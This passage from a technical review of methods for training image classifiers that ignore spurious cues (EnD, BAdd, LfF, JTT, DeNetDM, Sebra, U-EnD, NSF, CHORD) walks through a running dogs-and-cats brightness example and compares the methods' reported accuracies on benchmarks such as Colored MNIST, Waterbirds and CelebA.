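The method removed a smaller share of the errors on faces: 15% to 20% when the network predicted gender and discarded age, and 24% to 26% when it predicted age and discarded gender. This fits Kim and colleagues' suggestion that age and gender are entangled. A beard, for example, suggests both a man and an adult, so training an extractor to hide age may make it ignore beards, which also help to recognise gender. The researchers didn't test this explanation separately. When the network predicted age, the confusion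 loss alone scored 66.80% and 64.16% on the reversed sets, better than their method's 65.27% and 62.18%.

### EnD and BAdd

EnD, which Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto proposed in 2021, needs no second network. Its name stands for entangling and disentangling, and it adds one term for each to the class loss. With z for an image's features, scaled to length 1, the product zᵢ · zⱼ is 1 when two images have identical features and 0 when their features are unrelated. In outline, the terms are

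```
disentangling:   R⊥ =   average |zᵢ · zⱼ|  over pairs with the same cue value
entangling:      R∥ = − average  zᵢ · zⱼ   over pairs with the same class but different cue values

loss = class loss + α · R⊥ + β · R∥
```

The first term makes dark animals less similar to each other, so that darkness alone no longer groups them. The second, the entangling term, makes dark dogs more similar to bright dogs. On TB1 the entangling term would have no pairs to act on, because no two dogs in the set have different cue values. Even in the running example, a batch of 100 images has only two or three dark dogs on average.

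*BAdd* (2025) takes the opposite approach to Learning Not to Learn and gives the network the cue directly. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues start from the observation that, in standard training, a network that relies on the cue has near-zero loss on aligned images, and a batch with some conflicting images pushes it away from the cue. That raises the loss on the aligned majority, and the next batches push the network back towards the cue.

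BAdd breaks this cycle by adding a vector b, which encodes the cue, to the features before the last layer:

```
training:   prediction = last layer( features + b )
use:        prediction = last layer( features )
```

The vector b comes either from a separate classifier for the cue or directly from the bias labels. For a bright dog, b already favours "dog", so the loss is small and encoding brightness in the features would do little to reduce it. For a dark dog, b favours "cat", so the features must encode enough about shape to outweigh it. After training, the researchers remove b and adjust the last layer to work without it.

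They tested this on Biased-MNIST, where the background is coloured instead of the digit. The column headings give the share of aligned training images, and the test set is unbiased.

| Method | 99% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.8% | 79.5% | 62.5% | 11.8% |
| Learning Not to Learn | 86.0% | 72.5% | 57.2% | 18.2% |
| EnD | 94.8% | 94.0% | 82.7% | 59.5% |
| FairKL | 97.9% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 90.5% |
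| BAdd | 98.1% | 97.3% | 96.3% | 91.7% |

Learning Not to Learn does worse than standard training in three of the four columns, which is surprising given its large gains on Dogs and Cats. Its Dogs and Cats classifier started from ImageNet features, which may have given it a usable alternative to colour. Adversarial training is also sensitive to its settings. FairKL, which adjusts how similar the features of different images are, comes within about a point of BAdd in every column and nearly matches it when there is a single colour cue.

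BAdd's lead is much larger with two cues. When the digit and its background each had a colour that matched the class in 99% of training images, BAdd scored 69.5%, FairKL 42.0% and standard training 25.5%.

### Where the simple baselines still hold up

Idrissi and colleagues gave each method the same number of attempts to find good settings, and ran each setting five times. These are the worst-group accuracies on the two image collections:

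| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5% ± 1.0 | 79.7% ± 3.7 |
| Sampling all groups equally often | 87.6% ± 1.6 | 84.3% ± 1.8 |
| Cutting groups to equal size | 89.1% ± 1.1 | 85.6% ± 2.3 |
| Group DRO | 87.1% ± 3.4 | 86.9% ± 1.1 |

The last three are roughly equal, but cutting the groups to equal size took about a seventh as long as group DRO and stayed stable during long training. Standard training scored higher here than in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, where it reached only 63.7% and 47.8%, so part of the advantage that papers report over standard training depends on how well it was tuned.

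Multiplying a finished network's class scores by a factor for each class takes even less computation. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* reports that a method built on this idea makes standard training competitive with group DRO. A fixed factor per class should work when the errors fall mainly on one class, as with the bright cats in Lim and colleagues' experiment. If the network classifies dark dogs and bright cats equally badly, raising the score for "cat" improves accuracy on the cats but lowers it on the dogs.

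DFR remains hard to beat with a single cue. On Waterbirds, Sarridis and colleagues list it and BAdd with the same worst-group accuracy, 92.9%, and DFR has the slightly higher average. It also needs the fewest labels:

| Method | Bias labels needed for | Conflicting images needed in |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, equal-sized groups, group DRO, EnD | every training image | the training set |
| BAdd | every training image, or data for a separate cue classifier | the training set |
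| DFR | a small held-out set | the held-out set |
| Learning Not to Learn | every training image (computed for colour) | neither |

DFR is a riskier choice when there is more than one cue. UrbanCars consists of composite images in which both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. When both cues conflict with the class, accuracy falls by 45.2 points with DFR, 16.4 with group DRO and 3.9 with BAdd, compared with each method's accuracy on the training mix. Pet photographs could have the same problem if, for instance, the dogs are mostly pale and mostly outdoors.

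## Training without bias labels by reweighting the images a biased model gets wrong

A network's mistakes can partly replace missing bias labels, such as records of which animals are bright and which are dark. A network usually fits the bias-aligned images first, so the images it still gets wrong early in training are disproportionately bias-conflicting. A developer can train one network to rely on the spurious cue as heavily as possible, find the images it gets wrong, and give them more weight when training a second network. This works if the cue is easier to learn than the core feature and the training set contains some bias-conflicting images.

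### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues introduced Learning from Failure (LfF) in 2020, and many later methods build on it. It trains a biased network and a debiased network side by side:

1. Draw a batch of training images.
2. Compute the probability p that each network gives to the correct class of each image.
3. Update the biased network with a loss that favours images it already classifies well.
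4. Give each image a weight W, which is large if the biased network does much worse on it than the debiased network.
5. Multiply the debiased network's usual loss on each image by W, and update that network.
6. Repeat with the next batch. After training, discard the biased network.

The usual loss is called cross-entropy (CE). The loss in the third step is the *generalised cross-entropy* (GCE):

```
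CE  = −ln p
GCE = (1 − p^q) / q          with q above 0 and at most 1

gradient of GCE = p^q × gradient of CE

W = CE_biased / (CE_biased + CE_debiased)
```

As q approaches 0, GCE becomes CE. Nam and colleagues set q to 0.7, the value from the paper that introduced the loss. That paper used GCE to train on data with wrong labels, because the loss gives less weight to images whose labels contradict what the network has learned so far. In LfF, these are the conflicting images rather than mislabelled ones.

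Suppose the biased network gives the label "dog" a probability of 95% for a bright image of a dog and 5% for a dark one, while the debiased network gives 70% and 40%.

| | Bright dog (aligned) | Dark dog (conflicting) |
|---|---|---|
| p, biased network | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| p, debiased network | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| GCE factor, p^0.7 | 0.965 | 0.123 |
| CE of the biased network | 0.051 | 2.996 |
| CE of the debiased network | 0.357 | 0.916 |
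| Weight W | 0.13 | 0.77 |

The dark dog gets about six times the weight of the bright one. If all 500 conflicting images in the running example had the dark dog's weight and the other 9,500 had the bright dog's, the conflicting images would make up 24% of the total weight instead of 5%. The loss on a single image fluctuates during training, so Nam and colleagues compute W from a running average of each image's losses.

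### Why the biased network needs its own loss

With the usual loss, each image pulls on the network's scores with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. If a network uses only brightness and is 95% confident in its predictions, the 9,500 aligned images pull with a total strength of 9,500 × 0.05 = 475, and the 500 conflicting images pull the other way with 500 × 0.95 = 475. These totals balance, so becoming more confident about brightness no longer reduces the loss, and the network has to learn something about shape to improve further.

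GCE multiplies the first total by 0.965 and the second by 0.123, which gives about 458 and 58. Training now pushes the network mainly towards greater confidence about brightness and only weakly towards shape. On Colored MNIST, Nam and colleagues' biased network classified all aligned images correctly but did little better than random guessing on conflicting ones. A network with standard training got about half of the conflicting images right.

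The difference matters because W compares two networks. If both did equally well on every image, every weight would be ½, and LfF would amount to standard training with all losses halved. Nam and colleagues tested a version whose biased network used the usual loss. On Colored MNIST with 99% aligned images, its debiased network reached an unbiased accuracy of 49.90%, compared with 50.34% for standard training and 74.01% for full LfF.

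RUBi, a method from visual question answering, uses a biased model's output to mask the main model's predictions instead of reweighting the images. In a test on the same data, it scored 52.41%, so most of the gain seems to depend on reweighting.

### LfF's scores on coloured digits and corrupted photographs

The table gives unbiased accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Data and method | 95% aligned | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
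|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, standard training | 77.63% | 62.29% | 50.34% | 35.34% |
| Colored MNIST, LfF | 85.39% | 80.48% | 74.01% | 63.39% |
| Colored MNIST, group DRO | 84.50% | 76.30% | 71.33% | 59.67% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, standard training | 45.24% | 30.21% | 22.72% | 17.93% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, LfF | 59.95% | 49.43% | 41.37% | 31.66% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, group DRO | 53.15% | 40.19% | 32.11% | 29.26% |

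On Colored MNIST, the gain grows from about 8 points when 95% of the images are aligned to 28 points when 99.5% are. LfF's accuracy depended little on how closely the colours of a class cluster. With 99% of the images aligned, it stayed between 72.5% and 75.9% across a tenfold range of standard deviations. *SelecMix* (2022) reports similar results for conflicting images alone. When these made up 1% of the training set, LfF classified 71.40% of conflicting test images correctly, compared with 44.14% for standard training and 62.92% for EnD, which uses bias labels.

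LfF beats group DRO, which is surprising because group DRO uses bias labels. But group DRO is sensitive to regularisation and stopping time, so with better tuning it might have matched LfF.

The Corrupted CIFAR-10 results provide little evidence about brightness. The first version pairs each class with one of ten corruptions: brightness, snow, frost, fog, contrast, spatter, elastic distortion, JPEG compression, pixelation and saturation. Brightness is therefore the main cue for only one class. Nam and colleagues also built a second version with nine kinds of noise and blur plus unaltered images, which doesn't include brightness. LfF improved accuracy about as much there, from 41.27% to 58.57% with 95% aligned images and from 17.37% to 34.11% with 99.5%.

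Results on real photographs are mixed. In CelebA, with gender as the spurious cue, LfF raised accuracy on conflicting images from 52.52% to 81.24% for recognising blond hair, but only from 33.75% to 45.48% for heavy make-up. Nam and colleagues also collected Biased Action Recognition (BAR), a small set of photographs of six actions, each with a typical place, such as a rock wall for climbing. LfF raised accuracy on photographs with atypical places from 51.85% to 62.98%.

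Later comparisons did not reproduce the gain on BAR. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) reports 68.00% accuracy for standard training and 68.30% for LfF. The original gain was also surprising because Nam and colleagues had put the typical action-place pairs in the training set and the rest in the test set, which left almost no conflicting images to upweight. Some of that gain may therefore reflect a weak baseline, whose accuracy varied by about six points between runs.

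### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues published in 2021, works in sequence with standard training both times:

1. Train a network in the standard way for a few passes through the data.
2. List the training images it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network, giving every image on the list a larger weight.

LfF gives each image its own weight and keeps adjusting it, while JTT sorts the images into two sets only once, so the point at which its first model stops training is critical. A large network that trains for too long classifies every training image correctly, leaving no misclassified images to upweight, while one that stops too early makes errors unrelated to the bias as well. Developers usually choose the stopping point with a small validation set that has bias labels.

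Such a list can be very mixed. If a network made errors on the running example at the same rates as Lim and colleagues' pet classifier, the list would look like this:

| Group | Images | Error rate | Images on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright dogs | 4,750 | 6.2% | about 295 |
| Dark dogs | 250 | 6.2% | about 16 |
| Bright cats | 250 | 77.4% | about 194 |
| Dark cats | 4,750 | 9.4% | about 447 |

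Only 22% of the listed images are conflicting, but that is more than four times their share of the training set, and the list concentrates on bright cats, the group that most needs extra weight. If every listed image had a weight of 20, the conflicting images would make up 16% of the total weight, compared with 50% using weights based on bias labels. Lim and colleagues measured these error rates on test images after full training, so conflicting images may make up a larger share of a briefly trained network's errors on its training images.

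A developer can also select a fixed number of high-loss images. *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* (2024) trains a biased classifier with GCE and picks the 100 images with the highest loss. If most of the cats are dark, these should be mainly cats with light fur. In the version of Dogs and Cats with only 80 conflicting images, at least 20 of the 100 would be aligned.

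Neither JTT nor LfF is better on every dataset. *DeNetDM* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues, 2024) reports that JTT scored 53.03% on Colored MNIST when 99.5% of the images were aligned and 85.03% when 95% were. JTT therefore trails LfF by ten points in the first case and matches it in the second. For blond hair on CelebA, another comparison gives a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% for JTT, 70.6% for LfF and 47.2% for standard training.

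### Several biased models instead of one

Lee, Park and colleagues showed that LfF's biased network is less biased than it should be. Using data with 1% conflicting images, they compared it with a network they trained on bias labels so that it had to follow the cue. LfF's network did better on unbiased test images, which means it had also learned part of the core feature. This brought the weights of conflicting and aligned images closer together and made the debiased network less accurate.

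Their remedy, BiasEnsemble, removes likely conflicting images before the biased network sees them:

1. Train several networks briefly with GCE, each from different starting parameters.
2. Let each network vote that an image is conflicting if it gives the correct class a probability below a threshold.
3. Drop every image with a majority of such votes, for instance three out of five, and train the biased network on the rest.
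4. Use this network to compute weights for all images, including the dropped ones, and train the debiased network on the full set.

Voting helps because networks with different starting parameters pick up different parts of a cue. When the cue was gender, one network relied mainly on lips and another on hair. Brightness has fewer such parts, so a single network may capture it more reliably. Even so, one network could rely more on the brightness of the fur and another on that of the background.

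Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, found the same instability in a single biased classifier. On CelebA, the share of conflicting images among its errors changed a lot with the learning rate, and by up to four percentage points with the starting parameters alone. They replaced it with a committee of 30 to 40 small classifiers. Each member learns from its own random sample, of only 300 images on CelebA, so most samples contain few conflicting images. An image's weight depends on how many members classify it correctly:

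```
w = 1 / (share of members that are correct + 0.02)
```

An image that every member gets right has a weight of 0.98. The weight rises to 1.9 if half of them are right, 8.3 if a tenth are right, and 50 if none are. During training, the members also learn to imitate the main classifier on images outside their own samples. They gradually become less biased too, which shifts the weight towards images that are still difficult for the main classifier.

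For blond hair on CelebA, the committee method reached an unbiased accuracy of 88.90%, compared with 84.24% for LfF and 70.25% for standard training. The committee and the main classifier both use frozen features from a network trained without class labels, and these features account for more than half of the gain over standard training. Standard training on the same features reached 80.48%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 38.5%. The committee's weights raised that to 85.5%.

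These features make the method harder to interpret when the cue is brightness or colour. To learn them, Kim, Hwang and colleagues randomly changed the images' brightness, contrast, hue and saturation, and sometimes converted them to greyscale. (On CelebA they varied only brightness and contrast, because hair colour defined the class.) Training this way should remove part of a brightness cue before the committee starts. That would help the main classifier, but it could also make the committee members less biased by brightness, and so worse at finding dark dogs.

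### Weights from the focal loss

Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023), in *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, kept LfF's pair of networks but simplified the weight. They borrowed it from the focal loss, which an earlier group of researchers had designed to concentrate on hard images:

```
W = (1 − p_biased)^q
```

With q at 0.7, the bright dog from the earlier example gets a weight of 0.123 and the dark dog 0.965. These are the two GCE factors swapped, so the debiased network trains most on the images that are weighted least in the biased network's training. The focal weight doesn't depend on the debiased network, so a bright dog's weight stays low for as long as the biased network recognises the dog. In LfF, the weight rises towards ½ as the debiased network learns to classify the dog as well as the biased one does.

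The method also trains a decoder, a network that reconstructs the image from separate codes for the cue and the core feature. Changing the cue's code slightly and reconstructing the image can show a developer what the biased network relied on. On Colored MNIST, this regularly changed the colour and left the digit intact, though sometimes the change was too small to see.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues reran the older methods on Colored MNIST, drawing new colours and starting parameters for each run. The table gives unbiased accuracy, and the column headings give the share of conflicting training images.

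| Method | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.92% | 91.24% | 85.48% | 73.28% | 59.41% | 43.70% |
| LfF | 70.18% | 81.99% | 81.18% | 76.97% | 68.91% | 60.42% |
| Focal weights | 85.24% | 85.35% | 86.14% | 83.80% | 80.03% | 71.63% |

With few conflicting images, LfF and focal weights both beat standard training by a wide margin, and focal weights do best. To check that the weights were responsible for the difference, Vandenhirtz and colleagues put LfF's weights into their own architecture. With 0.5% conflicting images, this lowered accuracy from 71.63% to 64.17%. The simpler focal formula isn't always better, since LfF did better on Corrupted CIFAR-10 when conflicting images were rare (30.04% against 27.30% at 0.5%).

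In the rerun with 5% conflicting images, LfF scored lower than standard training, although Nam and colleagues had found a gain of almost eight points at that percentage. The rerun got a higher score for standard training and a lower one for LfF than they had. A developer whose data resemble the running example, which also has 5% conflicting images, can't rely on LfF to help.

### A deep branch for the cue and a shallow one for the shape

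DeNetDM, from 2024, gets its biased model from the architecture and computes no weights for the images. It adds the features of a deep network and a shallow network and passes the sum to a shared last layer:

```
prediction = last layer( deep features + shallow features )
```

The deep branch serves the same purpose as the cue vector in BAdd, but it doesn't need bias labels. Both branches learn colour quickly, but the deep branch retains less information about the digit. Once its features are enough to classify the aligned images, the remaining errors come mostly from conflicting images, and the shallow branch can reduce these errors by learning the digit.

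Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues support this with a theoretical bound, in which the chance that a deep layer keeps an attribute falls roughly as r^(−d), where d is the depth and r is the number of independent dimensions needed to describe the attribute. If colour needed two dimensions and shape three, the bound for shape would be 30% of that for colour at three layers and 13% at five. The derivation assumes that both attributes predict the class equally well, which isn't true of data with conflicting images, so the experiments are better evidence than the bound.

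They trained the two branches on Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images and tested each branch separately:

| Depth | Branch | Aligned images | Conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 layers | Deep | 99.92% | 1.92% |
| 5 and 3 layers | Shallow | 88.25% | 83.17% |
| 5 and 5 layers | First | 74.85% | 44.94% |
| 5 and 5 layers | Second | 88.57% | 17.25% |

The separation is nearly complete when the two branches have unequal depths. When their depths are equal, it depends on the starting parameters, and the first branch's accuracy on conflicting images had a standard deviation of 22 points across five runs.

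A shallow network may be too weak for complicated photographs, so a second stage trains a third network of any size. The developer freezes the first two branches and trains the new network in combination with the deep branch, so that the new network doesn't have to relearn the cue. The new network also learns to imitate the shallow branch's predictions. The developer then keeps only the third network. On Colored MNIST it reached 93.54% with 95% aligned images and 74.72% with 99.5% aligned images, about 8 and 11 points above Nam and colleagues' figures for LfF.

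The method's weak point is that its accuracy depends on the depths chosen for the two branches. With an eight-layer deep branch, a four-layer shallow branch classified 91.19% of conflicting images correctly, while a six-layer one classified 69.55% correctly. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues tuned the two branches on a small validation set with bias labels. They also expect the separation to become less reliable when the data contain several cues.

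### Ranking the images with Sebra

Kappiyath and colleagues address the problem of several cues with Sebra (2025), which sorts the images of each class from most to least spurious. It starts from the observation that a network learns the easiest cue first and tends to stop there, so harder cues stay hidden. Each pass through the data has three parts:

1. Set aside every image whose correct class now has a probability above a threshold. The images that leave first get the first ranks.
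2. Multiply the loss on each remaining image by p^(1/β), where β is a setting.
3. Update the network on the remaining images only.

The factor p^(1/β) has the same form as the GCE factor p^q, so within each pass the network concentrates on the easiest images left. Unlike GCE, the method then removes those images once the network has learned them. If most dogs in a data set were both pale and outdoors, the method might remove images of pale dogs on lawns first, then dogs with only one of the two cues, and dark dogs on sofas last.

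Kappiyath and colleagues tested the ranking on UrbanCars, which has background and object cues. They compared each ranking with the true one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ranking images by when a standard network learned them gave a τ of 0.12. Removing learned images raised this to 0.79, and adding the factor p^(1/β) raised it to 0.85.

The final classifier then learns from pairs of images of the same class. Training pushes apart the features of two images with the same rank, because they probably share a cue, and pulls together the features of an image and a later-ranked one. EnD did much the same using bias labels.

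These are the results of their comparison. The CelebA task was to recognise smiling, with age and gender as cues.

| Method | UrbanCars, worst group | CelebA, worst group | BAR, conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 33.2% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| LfF | 35.6% | 35.5% | 68.3% |
| JTT | 33.3% | 38.7% | 68.1% |
| Sebra | 73.8% | 65.3% | 75.4% |
| Group DRO | 75.7% | 37.9% | not reported |

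LfF and JTT hardly improve on standard training in any column. The detailed UrbanCars figures in *Sebra* suggest why. LfF reduced the accuracy lost on unusual backgrounds from 15.3 points to 11.6 but increased the loss on unusual objects from 11.2 to 18.4, so reducing the network's reliance on backgrounds apparently increased its reliance on objects. Sebra cut both losses, to 6.5 and 7.8 points. The worst-group scores for CelebA should be treated with more caution, because Group DRO lost only about nine points there when both cues conflicted with the class, which is hard to reconcile with a worst-group accuracy of 37.9%.

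This comparison includes no brightness or colour cues. Sebra's main advantage may be smaller when there is only one such simple cue. Its ranking also has the known weakness of placing mislabelled images among the least spurious ones.

### When the core feature is easier to learn

All these methods need the cue to be easier to learn than the core feature. When it isn't, as when Nam and colleagues made colour the target and the digit the cue, a method that looks for bias will find something else:

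- LfF's biased network learns the core feature. The images with large weights are then the ones whose class is hard to recognise for any reason, such as odd poses and blurred pictures.
- JTT puts the same kinds of image on its list. If there are few errors, the second round differs little from standard training, but a large weight can make a handful of odd images dominate it.
- A committee that has learned the core feature agrees on most images and gives them weights near 1. The few that every member misses still get a weight of about 50.
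- The focal weight ignores most images, because the biased network recognises them. The debiased network has to learn mainly from the hard ones.
- DeNetDM's deep branch would presumably take the core feature and leave the cue to the shallow branch. The final network would then imitate the wrong branch and could rely on the cue more than a standard network does.
- Sebra would rank the clearest examples of the class first, and its pairs would teach the classifier to ignore what they have in common.

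Nobody in these studies ran all six methods on such a task, so the list is inferred from how the methods work. The nearest evidence is the rerun by Vandenhirtz and colleagues. With 20% conflicting images, LfF scored almost 25 points below standard training and focal weights almost 10 points below. They conclude that colour was probably no longer the easier attribute to learn. But colour is as visible in these images as in the others. The difference is that it predicts the digit less reliably. It is more likely that the biased network had enough conflicting images to learn the digits as well, so its errors no longer identified those images.

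DeNetDM still worked in this range. With 20% conflicting images, its deep branch classified only 3.23% of them correctly, while its shallow branch classified 94.49% correctly. The method works only if the deep network relies mainly on colour, but it doesn't depend on a list of errors.

As Vandenhirtz and colleagues point out, the field has no theoretical definition of how easy an attribute is to learn, so a developer can't verify the assumption in advance. For brightness, a program can check during training by comparing the brightness of the animals in the most heavily weighted images with the average for their class. If the dogs in these images are unusually dark or the cats unusually bright, the biased network has learned to use brightness. If their brightness is typical of their class, the network has learned something else, and the weights will do little to help the classifier recognise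 dark dogs.

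## Training without bias labels by inferring groups or making new examples

Reweighting changes how much each image counts but leaves the training set unchanged. A developer without bias labels can also have a program guess them, for instance by sorting the pets into those that look bright and those that look dark, and then use the guesses in a method that normally needs real labels. Another option is to make new images of combinations that are rare in the training set, such as dark dogs.

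### Clustering the features of a biased network

Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*, adapted EnD to data without bias labels. Their method, U-EnD, has five steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way. If the cue is easier to learn than the class, the network's features will mostly encode the cue.
2. Compute the features of a separate validation set and compress them with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which they vary most.
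3. Group the compressed features with k-means, which places k centres so that the squared distances from the images to their nearest centres add up to as little as possible. Try every k from 2 to 15 and keep the one that separates the clusters best.
4. Give each training image the number of its nearest centre as its bias label.
5. Train a new network with EnD, using these labels.

EnD works without anyone identifying what the clusters represent. If the pets fall into clusters 1 and 2, it works equally well whichever cluster holds the bright animals. Barbano and colleagues fit the clusters to validation images because the network may have overfitted the training images. Their validation set is unbiased, which helps a great deal because a cluster of red images then contains all ten digits.

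They tested U-EnD on Biased-MNIST, where the background colour is the cue. They don't report how often the clusters match the true colours, but two results give indirect evidence. When 99.9% of the training images were aligned, a standard network recognised only about 10% of the digits in an unbiased test set, while its predictions matched the background colour almost every time, so its features should cluster by colour. The second result is the accuracy of the final network, shown in the table. The column headings give the share of aligned training images, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

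| Method | 99% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.1% | 72.1% | 33.4% | 10.4% |
| U-EnD, clusters from epoch 80 | 88.1% | 74.4% | 82.2% | 53.9% |
| U-EnD, clusters from epoch 10 | 93.5% | 92.9% | 85.9% | 55.3% |
| EnD with the true colours | 96.0% | 93.9% | 83.7% | 52.3% |

Under the strongest bias, guessed labels work as well as true ones. With 99.5% aligned images, the result depends on when the first network stops training. Barbano and colleagues also gave EnD deliberately useless labels in this setting. Labels identical to the digit classes led to 72.3% accuracy, and random labels to 66.7%. Clusters from epoch 80 led to 74.4%, which is barely better, so they probably reflected the digits more than the colours. With 99% aligned images, U-EnD with these late clusters scores a point lower than standard training, which contradicts the paper's claim that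 U-EnD always improves on it significantly.

The researchers explain the effect of timing with a number φ, the share of conflicting images that a network classifies by the cue. If a share ρ of the training images is aligned and the network makes no other kind of error, then

```
share of predictions that match the cue = ρ + φ · (1 − ρ)
```

In the running example, ρ is 0.95, so a network whose predictions match brightness on 98% of the images has a φ of 0.6. On Biased-MNIST, the networks relied on colour most in the early epochs, and under a weaker bias they could later rely on it less.

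Results on faces are less consistent. For blond hair on CelebA, U-EnD matched LfF's unbiased accuracy, at about 84%, but got only 73% to 74% of the conflicting images right, compared with 81% for LfF and 87% for EnD with true labels. On the celebrity photographs that Kim and colleagues had used, U-EnD trained on younger women and older men recognised gender in 81.3% of the reversed images, compared with 65.5% for EnD with the recorded ages. Barbano and colleagues suspect that many of those ages are wrong. When the task was to predict age and the cue was gender, which is recorded more reliably, U-EnD did better than EnD when trained on one pairing of age and gender (80.4% to 76.0%) but worse when trained on the opposite pairing (70.8% to 74.3%). Although the training set for these tests contained no conflicting images, the method had access to some because the validation images came from the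 reversed set.

### Splitting each class by distance

Two newer methods keep the biased network's features fixed and correct only the steps that follow. Like last-layer retraining, they assume the features still encode the core feature. Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), from *Let Samples Speak*, starts with each class's centroid, the average of its images' features.

Suppose a network describes each pet with two numbers, brightness and shape. Brightness is 2 for bright animals and −2 for dark ones, and shape is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. If 95% of the dogs are bright and 95% of the cats are dark, the dog centroid is at (1.8, 1) and the cat centroid is at (−1.8, −1).

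| | Position | Squared distance to dog centroid | Squared distance to cat centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright dog | (2, 1) | 0.04 | 18.44 |
| Dark dog | (−2, 1) | 14.44 | 4.04 |

The dark dog is closer to the cats than to the other dogs, so NSF puts it in a minority subset of the class. For a simple model of this kind, *Let Samples Speak* proves when the split is exactly right. If shape has the values ±1 and brightness ±B, the condition is equivalent to

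```
(2ρ − 1) · B² > 1
```

With 95% aligned images, B only has to exceed 1.05, so brightness can be almost as weak as shape. With 75%, B has to exceed 1.41. If brightness is too weak, dark dogs stay closer to the dog centroid and the method doesn't find them. The paper acknowledges that this may limit NSF under weaker biases.

NSF requires only that the cue has a large effect on the features, not that it is simple. Still, the distance rule selects exactly the images that a nearest-centroid classifier would get wrong, so it is closely related to JTT's list of errors. A small dog with pointed ears could also end up in the minority subset, whatever its colour.

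NSF then estimates where each class's centroid would be without the bias, by averaging the centroids of its two subsets with equal weight. For the dogs this gives (0, 1) and for the cats (0, −1). Next it learns a transformation t that moves the images of each class towards this neutral point:

```
t(z) = s · (z − c) + c
```

Each feature has its own scaling factor s and c, both shared by all classes. In the example, brightness should become 0 for every animal, so its factor shrinks to 0, while the factor for shape stays at 1. Finally, NSF trains a new last layer on the transformed features. Half of each batch comes from the majority subsets, and half from the minority images that the transformation has moved back to their own class.

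On Waterbirds, the transformation alone raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 87.9%, and balanced batches alone raised it to 86.9%. Using both raised it to 91.4%. Fitting the transformation with random images in place of the two subsets gave only 74.0% for the network without a new last layer, so the split contains useful information.

### CHORD's test of each split

A split based on one network's features may mix the cue with other differences, such as pose. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CHORD, which collects splits from several networks and tests each split in the features of the target network, the one being debiased. Most of the image experiments use six pretrained encoders as the extra networks, including CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, and DINO, which learned from pictures alone. CHORD's first two authors also worked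 on NSF.

1. *Split.* In each encoder's features, compute the class centroids and mark every image that is closer to another class's centroid as an outlier. Do the same in the target network's own features.
2. *Test.* For each split, compute the neutral points in the target network's features and fit a transformation like NSF's. Keep an outlier only if it is also an outlier in the target network's own features and the transformation brings it closest to its own class.
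3. *Weight.* Give each image that passes a sampling weight, which is larger if several splits support it.
4. *Retrain.* Train a new last layer on equal numbers of these images and of the target network's ordinary images, all transformed according to the target network's own split.

The example shows why the test should reject an irrelevant split. Suppose an encoder separates the dogs into indoor and outdoor photographs, each with 5% dark dogs. Both subsets then have their centroid at (1.8, 1), so the dogs' neutral point is there too. Brightness still helps bring dogs and cats to their separate neutral points, so its scaling factor stays large. A dark dog remains closest to the cats and fails the test. If the encoder instead separates bright dogs from dark dogs, the brightness factor falls to about 0 and the dark dog moves to (0, 1), the neutral point for dogs.

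For the weights, every split distributes the same total, divided equally among the classes in which it found something. CHORD then averages over the splits. If split A keeps 20 dark dogs and split B keeps 10, and both also keep some bright cats, a dark dog found by both gets

```
½ · ( 1/(2 · 20) + 1/(2 · 10) ) = 0.0375
```

A dog found only by A gets a weight of 0.0125, so it appears in training a third as often. On CelebA, giving all the selected images equal weight lowered worst-group accuracy from 89.1% to 86.8%. Accuracy on the worst group was 84.3% when only the target network's own split was used.

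The test also works in practice. When Li and colleagues added a completely random split to the target network's own, worst-group accuracy was 83.4% with the test and 77.1% without it. But enough bad splits can still do harm. Replacing the splits of all six encoders with random ones lowered worst-group accuracy from 89.1% to 75.3%, well below the accuracy with the target network's split alone.

### Scores on birds, faces and X-rays

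The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. Only group DRO and DFR use bias labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% (97.3%) | 47.2% (95.6%) | 31.2% (89.8%) |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8% (95.0%) | 83.4% (91.4%) | not reported |
| NSF | 91.1% (95.7%) | 84.3% (88.7%) | 70.2% (81.9%) |
| CHORD | 93.1% (95.5%) | 89.1% (90.8%) | 71.4% (81.6%) |
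| Group DRO | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 74.5% (78.9%) |
| DFR | 92.9% (94.2%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | not reported |

On the first two data sets, CHORD matches methods that use bias labels. Its lead over other label-free methods is sometimes small. On CelebA, it beat Correct-n-Contrast, an older method that scored 88.8%, by less than CHORD's standard deviation of half a point.

None of the main tests has brightness or colour as a known cue. The cue is the background on Waterbirds and gender on CelebA. For CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, *Let Samples Speak* names no specific cue, though its heat maps suggest that the standard network looked at medical devices. The closest test to a colour cue swaps the roles on CelebA, so the network predicts gender and blond hair is the cue. CHORD raised worst-group accuracy there from 87.2% to 96.0%, and NSF raised it from 90.6% to 92.4% in its own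 test.

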